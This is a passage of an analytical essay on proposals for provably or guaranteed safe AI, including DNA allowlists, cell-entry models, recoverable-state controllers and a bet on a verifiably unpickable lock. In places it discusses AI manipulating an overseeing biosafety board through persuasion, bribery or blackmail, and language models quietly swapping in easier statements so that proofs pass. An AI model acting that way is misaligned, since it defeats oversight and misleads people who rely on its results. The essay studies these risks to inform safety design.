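Dickson's fourth challenge is that AI will help with proofs sooner than with modelling and specification. He says AI could not yet build complete, workable models of physics or gather enough data to model human biology. Both examples are modelling tasks, so he offers no separate evidence about specification.

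Dickson then argues that even AGI might not be enough. He takes an AGI to be roughly equal to a human expert, notes that human experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems, and doubts that several orders of magnitude more expert labour would bring a breakthrough. This is one of his weaker arguments. A million expert-level systems would put in ten million hours of work in ten hours, and a field's history is a poor guide to what happens when its workforce grows that fast. Slow experiments on cells and people are more likely to hold them up. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic of the proposals, emphasizes that obstacle in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that proofs about DNA would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann thinks AI tools may soon extend formal modelling to much more complex systems, but accepts that people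 can reasonably disagree about how soon.

Omohundro was more hopeful. In a 2024 comment on the post, he wrote that several experts expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD in theorem proving by 2026, and that he believed this would lead to many safety applications. AI has since moved in that direction. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Thomas, 2026) quotes a message to a system safety mailing list in which Derek Jones treats it as well known that language models have been solving mathematical problems and using Lean to check the proofs.

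This is evidence about the step that Dickson had already expected AI to improve. When mathematicians agree on what a problem means, they can compare the Lean statement with the one they know, but there is no agreed statement of harmlessness to use in the same way. Work on software has also mostly started from a given specification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a task in which a person writes the code and an AI proves that it meets its specification. The success rate had been 68 per cent the year before. The pump's first program would have counted as a success, because success in this task means that the code matches the specification.

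AI can also introduce a gap when it does the translating. In the message that Thomas quotes, Jones warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into one that is easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent, and that sometimes they are not. A proof checker will accept the result, because the proof of the easier statement is sound. Jones describes how this failure happens but doesn't say how often. Measuring its frequency would require an independent record of what people wanted, such as outcomes they had already labelled acceptable or unacceptable, to compare with what the AI's specification allows.

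Dalrymple and colleagues propose training two models together. One translates ordinary mathematical text into formal statements, and the other tries to prove them. A translation counts as correct, and becomes training data, if the formal statement can be proved and is as useful for proving other results as the informal original. Without the test of usefulness, training would favour the easy substitutes that Jones describes. The test makes sense in mathematics because theorems depend on one another, but it would be hard to apply to a rule about harmful DNA, since no body of established results depends on that rule being right.

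Learning a specification from human choices has a different weakness, which the paper acknowledges. If people's preferences are represented by a reward function, which gives outcomes numerical scores, most kinds of data can't identify a single function, even in unlimited amounts. Several functions fit everything people have done but give different scores in situations nobody has met, and an adversary would look for those situations.

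The most promising way for AI to help may be the more modest one that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, which is to criticize specifications and find cases where two candidates differ. An AI asked to attack the pump's first specification would probably find the ten presses immediately, and any nurse could say that the result was unacceptable. It would help less with a viral fragment that is useful for both a vaccine and a weapon. The AI could find the case and describe it accurately, but biologists might still disagree about whether the machine should make the fragment.

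## Narrower specifications offered in reply

Several defenders of provable safety answered Dickson by proposing narrower specifications, which either leave out harm altogether or replace it with a condition that a computer could check without simulating a human body. This makes the proofs much easier, but someone still has to show that meeting the narrower specification keeps people safe.

### A list of approved sequences

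Omohundro made the simplest proposal in a comment under Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He wrote that he and Tegmark assumed a whitelist of approved DNA sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up, and were not proposing a system that automatically works out which DNA is safe for humans. The proof would show only that a machine refuses any sequence not on the list.

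He had already sketched the mechanism under Dickson's post. A governing body signs each approved sequence cryptographically, using a secret key, and the machine checks the signature before it starts. If A is the set of signed sequences, the specification is

the machine makes x only if x ∈ A.

An engineer could prove this in much the same way as for the two motors, by showing that the controlling program can't reach the command to begin synthesis unless the signature check has succeeded for that same sequence. The proof involves no biology, so Dickson's argument about simulating whole bodies doesn't apply to it. It does rest on the assumption that nobody can forge a signature. Omohundro acknowledges that cryptographers can't prove such assumptions and instead add them as axioms.

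People are safe only if everything in A is harmless, and the board has to judge that without a proof. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds complains that adding a world model and a specification only moves the problem around without solving it. The list also moves the problem, but that can be worthwhile, because a board can spend weeks on a decision, order experiments and withdraw an approval later. However, an AI that can't get past the machine may try to influence the biosafety board, which is a small group with a great deal of power. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn that an AGI could probably manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and that giving small groups too much power makes them targets.

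The allowlist is also narrower than what Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023, which is what Dickson answered. They described design software that would release only designs "provably safe for humans", and they mentioned no list of approved sequences. A signed list would fit the rest of their scheme, because the hardware they proposed could check cryptographic signatures. Their sentence about synthesis machines, which would need "a proof of safety" to operate, could just about mean a proof that the sequence is on the list. The sentence about design software can't mean that, because a new design isn't on any list yet.

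A commenter under Dickson's post accuses him of attacking a straw man. The commenter agrees that simulating entire human bodies for years would show whether any given DNA was safe, and that nobody can do it, but says the researchers had proposed to check narrower questions, and quotes one of their examples, "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". Proving that would require the sequences of those pathogens and a rule for recognizing them, but no simulation. The complaint is therefore fair for that example, but less so for Example 4.7, the one Dickson was discussing, which requires the agent to refuse any sequence that someone could use to produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical.

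Official screening of DNA orders works more like the commenter's example than like an allowlist. The framework that the White House science office issued in 2024 initially defined a sequence of concern as one whose best match was a regulated pathogen or toxin. Officials planned to extend the definition in October 2026 to other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered them to revise or replace the framework. The initial and extended definitions both start from known dangers, so screening based on them can miss a dangerous sequence that nobody has recognized yet.

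An allowlist would refuse that sequence, along with nearly everything else. There are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences just 100 letters long, so any board will approve only a tiny share of them, and a laboratory that designs new sequences would have to wait for a decision on each. Omohundro accepts this kind of restriction. He says that where nobody can tell what is safe, society should be "incredibly conservative" and leave the creator of a system to demonstrate its safety. In a comment under *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 essay that Omohundro co-wrote, Hatfield-Dodds sets an exercise for anyone who thinks safety and research are easy to balance. He asks them to specify safety for a biology lab in a way that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, who works on securing DNA synthesis. An allowlist doesn't solve this exercise, because the board would still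 have to make that judgment for each sequence.

### Whether this machine is the one in the proof

The allowlist also relies heavily on the hardware, because a correct program for checking signatures protects nobody if the machine is running a different program. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) makes the general point that proofs of software correctness give assurance between the implementation and the specification, but none "between the spec and the world".

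Anyone can check a mathematical proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs about AI systems will let parties who barely trust one another agree that a system is safe. Dickson's fifth challenge is how those parties would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Its wiring might differ from the design, or it might have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. To find out, an inspector might need the full design documents and permission to take the machine apart down to its smallest pieces, and that much access would create new security risks. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs will need intensive and continuous physical inspection, which he doubts the leading AI companies would accept.

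Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof certificate to a particular system and show that nobody has altered it since. Special hardware could support this. She adds that to be really confident, people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware, which concedes much of Dickson's point. Suppose a chip identifies itself with a secret key. A customer who checks the identification learns that the chip holds the key, but the check would also succeed if someone at the factory had added a backdoor before installing the key.

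Tegmark and Omohundro had considered such attacks a year before Dickson's post. They cite a chip in which a rare instruction charges a hidden capacitor, eventually opening a backdoor. They suggest countering this with protected manufacturing, a secure record of where each chip has been since, and designs that make dangerous flaws easy to detect. To counter later tampering, they suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation and electric and magnetic fields, with a rule for when the device should erase its own keys. Erasing the keys makes the device harder to take over but easier to disable, since an attacker who only wants to stop it can set off the sensors. They would like a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack, which they list as one of the unsolved problems.

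Dickson's fifth challenge still applies to the allowlist, but it is a smaller problem than the ones he raised about biology. Engineers design the machine, can make it simple, and can say fairly exactly what counts as tampering, which nobody can do for a human body. But even a perfect machine would protect people only from its own misuse. In 2024 Omohundro pointed out that many suppliers sold synthesis machines for a few thousand dollars with no controls on what they would make, and a proof about a new model does not secure the machines already sold.

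### Ruling out entry into human cells

Ammann thinks a proof could cover some of the biology too. She agrees with Dickson that a precise forecast, such as how many times a particular person will cough after catching a virus, would take an impossible amount of measurement and computing. But a guarantee that a virus won't infect anyone needs less of both. A virus has to get into human cells to infect a person, so it would be enough to compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair could let the virus in. The model used for this proof leaves out the immune system, the organs and the course of the illness.

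This is a sound overapproximation. Let D be the viruses that can really infect people and E the viruses for which the model can't rule out entry. The model is sound if

D ⊆ E,

and a machine that refuses everything in E will then never make a virus that infects people. It doesn't matter to safety that E also contains many harmless viruses. What would be proved is that the model finds no way in for any virus the machine accepts. It would remain unproved that the model describes each interaction correctly and that looking at one pair at a time is enough.

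A sound model can still be too imprecise to be useful. Omohundro gives an example in the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*. Suppose a program computes x − x, and the verifier is told only that x lies between 0 and 1. The crudest method treats the two x's as if they could differ, so it gives a range from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or −1 to 1. That range includes the true answer, 0, but also many values that can't occur. Splitting the input into 1,000 equal pieces narrows the range to between −0.001 and 0.001, but with ten variables the same splitting produces 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ cases. Omohundro says that better methods track how the variables are related, and he expects advanced AI provers to find accurate bounds. Another commenter reports that such ranges become extremely wide even for tiny neural networks on toy tasks.

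The cell-entry test could have a similar problem. Suppose a virus has 30 proteins and the model includes 3,000 proteins on the surfaces of cells, which makes 90,000 pairs. The machine refuses an order if the model flags any pair. If the model wrongly flags one harmless pair in 10,000, independently of the others, a harmless virus will trigger nine false alarms on average, and the machine will refuse almost every order. For the machine to accept nine in ten harmless viruses, the model could wrongly flag only about one pair in 850,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a cautious model of each interaction may not produce a usable machine.

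Better modelling would reduce the false alarms, but the test would still rule out some helpful gene therapies, a drawback Ammann mentions. Many of these therapies use a modified virus to carry a gene into the patient's cells, so the test would correctly classify them as able to enter. They would fail because the specification forbids entry, even when it is harmless. This specification gap errs on the side of caution, but it would deny sick people treatments that could help them.

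Ammann's remedy is to build a collection of antibodies, each able to neutralize one of the proteins that might help a virus enter cells. The machine would refuse only sequences for which no antibody could be found, and health services would watch for the rest and make the antibodies where patients needed them. She calls the result a "civilisational immune system" and says it is too hard for current capabilities. It would let useful therapies through, but while the original test aims to show that an approved virus can't infect anyone, under this scheme an approved virus may be able to infect people, and their safety would depend on doctors noticing it and treating them in time. Proving them safe would require modelling hospitals, supply chains and the virus's later mutations, which brings back much of the complexity that the original test avoided.

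The test also covers only infection, so it leaves out sequences for making toxins, viruses that attack crops, and Dickson's second example, DNA that does damage after someone inserts it into a person's cells. Ammann's reply is a good answer to Dickson's claim that only a complete simulation would be enough, because it shows what a much smaller model might look like, but it doesn't address his point that a sequence can cause harm in many ways, each of which needs its own model.

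### Proving that a system can recover

Ammann's third suggestion is for systems that act continuously, such as the controls of a power grid. Engineers pair an advanced controller, which may be an AI that nobody understands, with a simple, cautious backup. They then prove that the system always stays in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can keep it safe, rather than trying to prove that everything the advanced controller might do is safe.

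A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, with a backup controller that only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is v²/2b = 400/10 = 40 metres, so the car is recoverable as long as it has more than 40 metres left. If the advanced controller proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for the next half second, the car would travel 10.25 metres, reach 21 metres per second and then need 44.1 metres to stop. A gatekeeper can allow this if the obstacle is more than 54.35 metres away, and otherwise have the backup brake. If the car starts in a recoverable state and the gatekeeper checks every step, the car never hits the obstacle, by the same kind of induction used for the two motors. The check looks only half a second ahead and requires no knowledge of how the advanced controller works. Ammann describes a version that looks at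 least two steps ahead.

The proof assumes that the brakes achieve the stated deceleration and that the sensors detect the obstacle in time. Someone also has to decide that the car must avoid collisions. Ammann says that with this design engineers don't necessarily need to specify "some holistic notion of safety", which is true, but they do need a list of unsafe states, because "recoverable" has no meaning without one. The method therefore helps a great deal with prediction, because the model doesn't have to predict as far ahead, but it helps much less with specification. For a car or a power grid, that list is fairly short and engineers largely agree on it.

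The method suits Dickson's main examples poorly because the harm in them is hard to undo. A backup controller cannot recall a virus once it is spreading. The DNA machine would have to refuse the order before making the sequence, so it would need some other way to tell which sequences are dangerous. A false belief is also hard to correct once a chatbot has spread it.

Ammann concedes Dickson's point about chatbots, one of his three examples. She doesn't think guaranteed safe AI is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because language is such an open domain that formally specifying safety "seems intractable". She also considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their actions average out over a large population. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and research processes, where the science is well understood.

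Ammann does offer a way to get useful answers from an AI that might manipulate its users. The AI must prove that its solution is correct and also that it is the only correct one. It can then give that answer or decline, a choice between two options that carries at most one bit of information. In general, if there are k acceptable answers, the choice can carry up to

log₂(k + 1) bits,

which is 1 bit when k = 1 and 10 bits when k = 1,023. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, engineers could put a limit on this number instead. The specification needs no definition of manipulation, since it simply leaves the AI very little room for it. The price is that the method excludes most of what people use chatbots for, because a request for advice or an essay has an enormous number of acceptable answers. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would qualify, and the discussion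 contains no estimate.

### Hatfield-Dodds's rejoinder and the lock bet

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted the guaranteed safe AI paper, and he turned down an offer to be a co-author. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he objects that advocates defend the approach as feasible for closed and well-understood domains, which excludes natural language, but argue that it matters because the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. He acknowledges that different advocates often make the two arguments. The criticism still fits the replies to Dickson fairly well, because the easiest property to prove, that a machine obeys a list, is also the furthest from the claim that a new design is safe for humans.

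Dickson also calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can produce sound overapproximations that aren't vacuous (too cautious to be informative). He likes Ammann's idea of monitoring systems while they run but says it would be pointless if engineers really had a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful, because the guarantees are relative to a world model and a monitor can catch errors in that model, but his objection is a reasonable complaint about the word "guaranteed". He describes the programme as "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Ben Goldhaber, who wrote the 2024 essay with Omohundro, called this unfair because the guaranteed safe AI paper was less than a year old and funders were already paying for projects that should serve as tests. He agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

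The two men had already bet on one. Among the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro propose in *Provably Safe AI* is a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail in design or manufacture or the lock would turn out to be pickable. He staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the verification doesn't show that nobody can pick it mechanically, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent copies.
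- If a lock passes that test, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds.
- If it is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, or nobody credible tried to pick them, each man gives half his stake to a charity they agree on.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it in advance.
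- Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, settles disputes, and said he would probably defer to a majority vote of that team.

The bet is a good test of Dickson's first challenge, that nobody will obtain strong proofs about physical behaviour, because a lock is a physical object far simpler than a virus or a drone. It also poses a small specification problem, which is to define what counts as picking the lock. Before the two men agreed on terms, one commenter asked whether using an unusual custom-built device would count. Another replied that any definition would have unanticipated holes, that finding a good one was much of the difficulty, and that it would be better to let an arbiter judge the definition used in the proof. Omohundro would again specify a class of attackers, and he would like the part of the lock that reads the key to be physically separate from the part that checks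 it, so that an attacker can't learn anything about the right key.

In a later, undated comment, Goldhaber wrote that his probability had fallen below 10 per cent because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed things up. Leaving aside a neutral result, he needs a 1 in 11 chance of winning (about 9 per cent) to break even at these stakes, so his new estimate put the bet's expected value for him near zero or negative. The discussion records no resolution, and the first deadline falls on 31 December 2026. If Hatfield-Dodds wins then because nobody built a lock, the result will be better evidence of how little people worked on the idea than of whether such a lock is possible.
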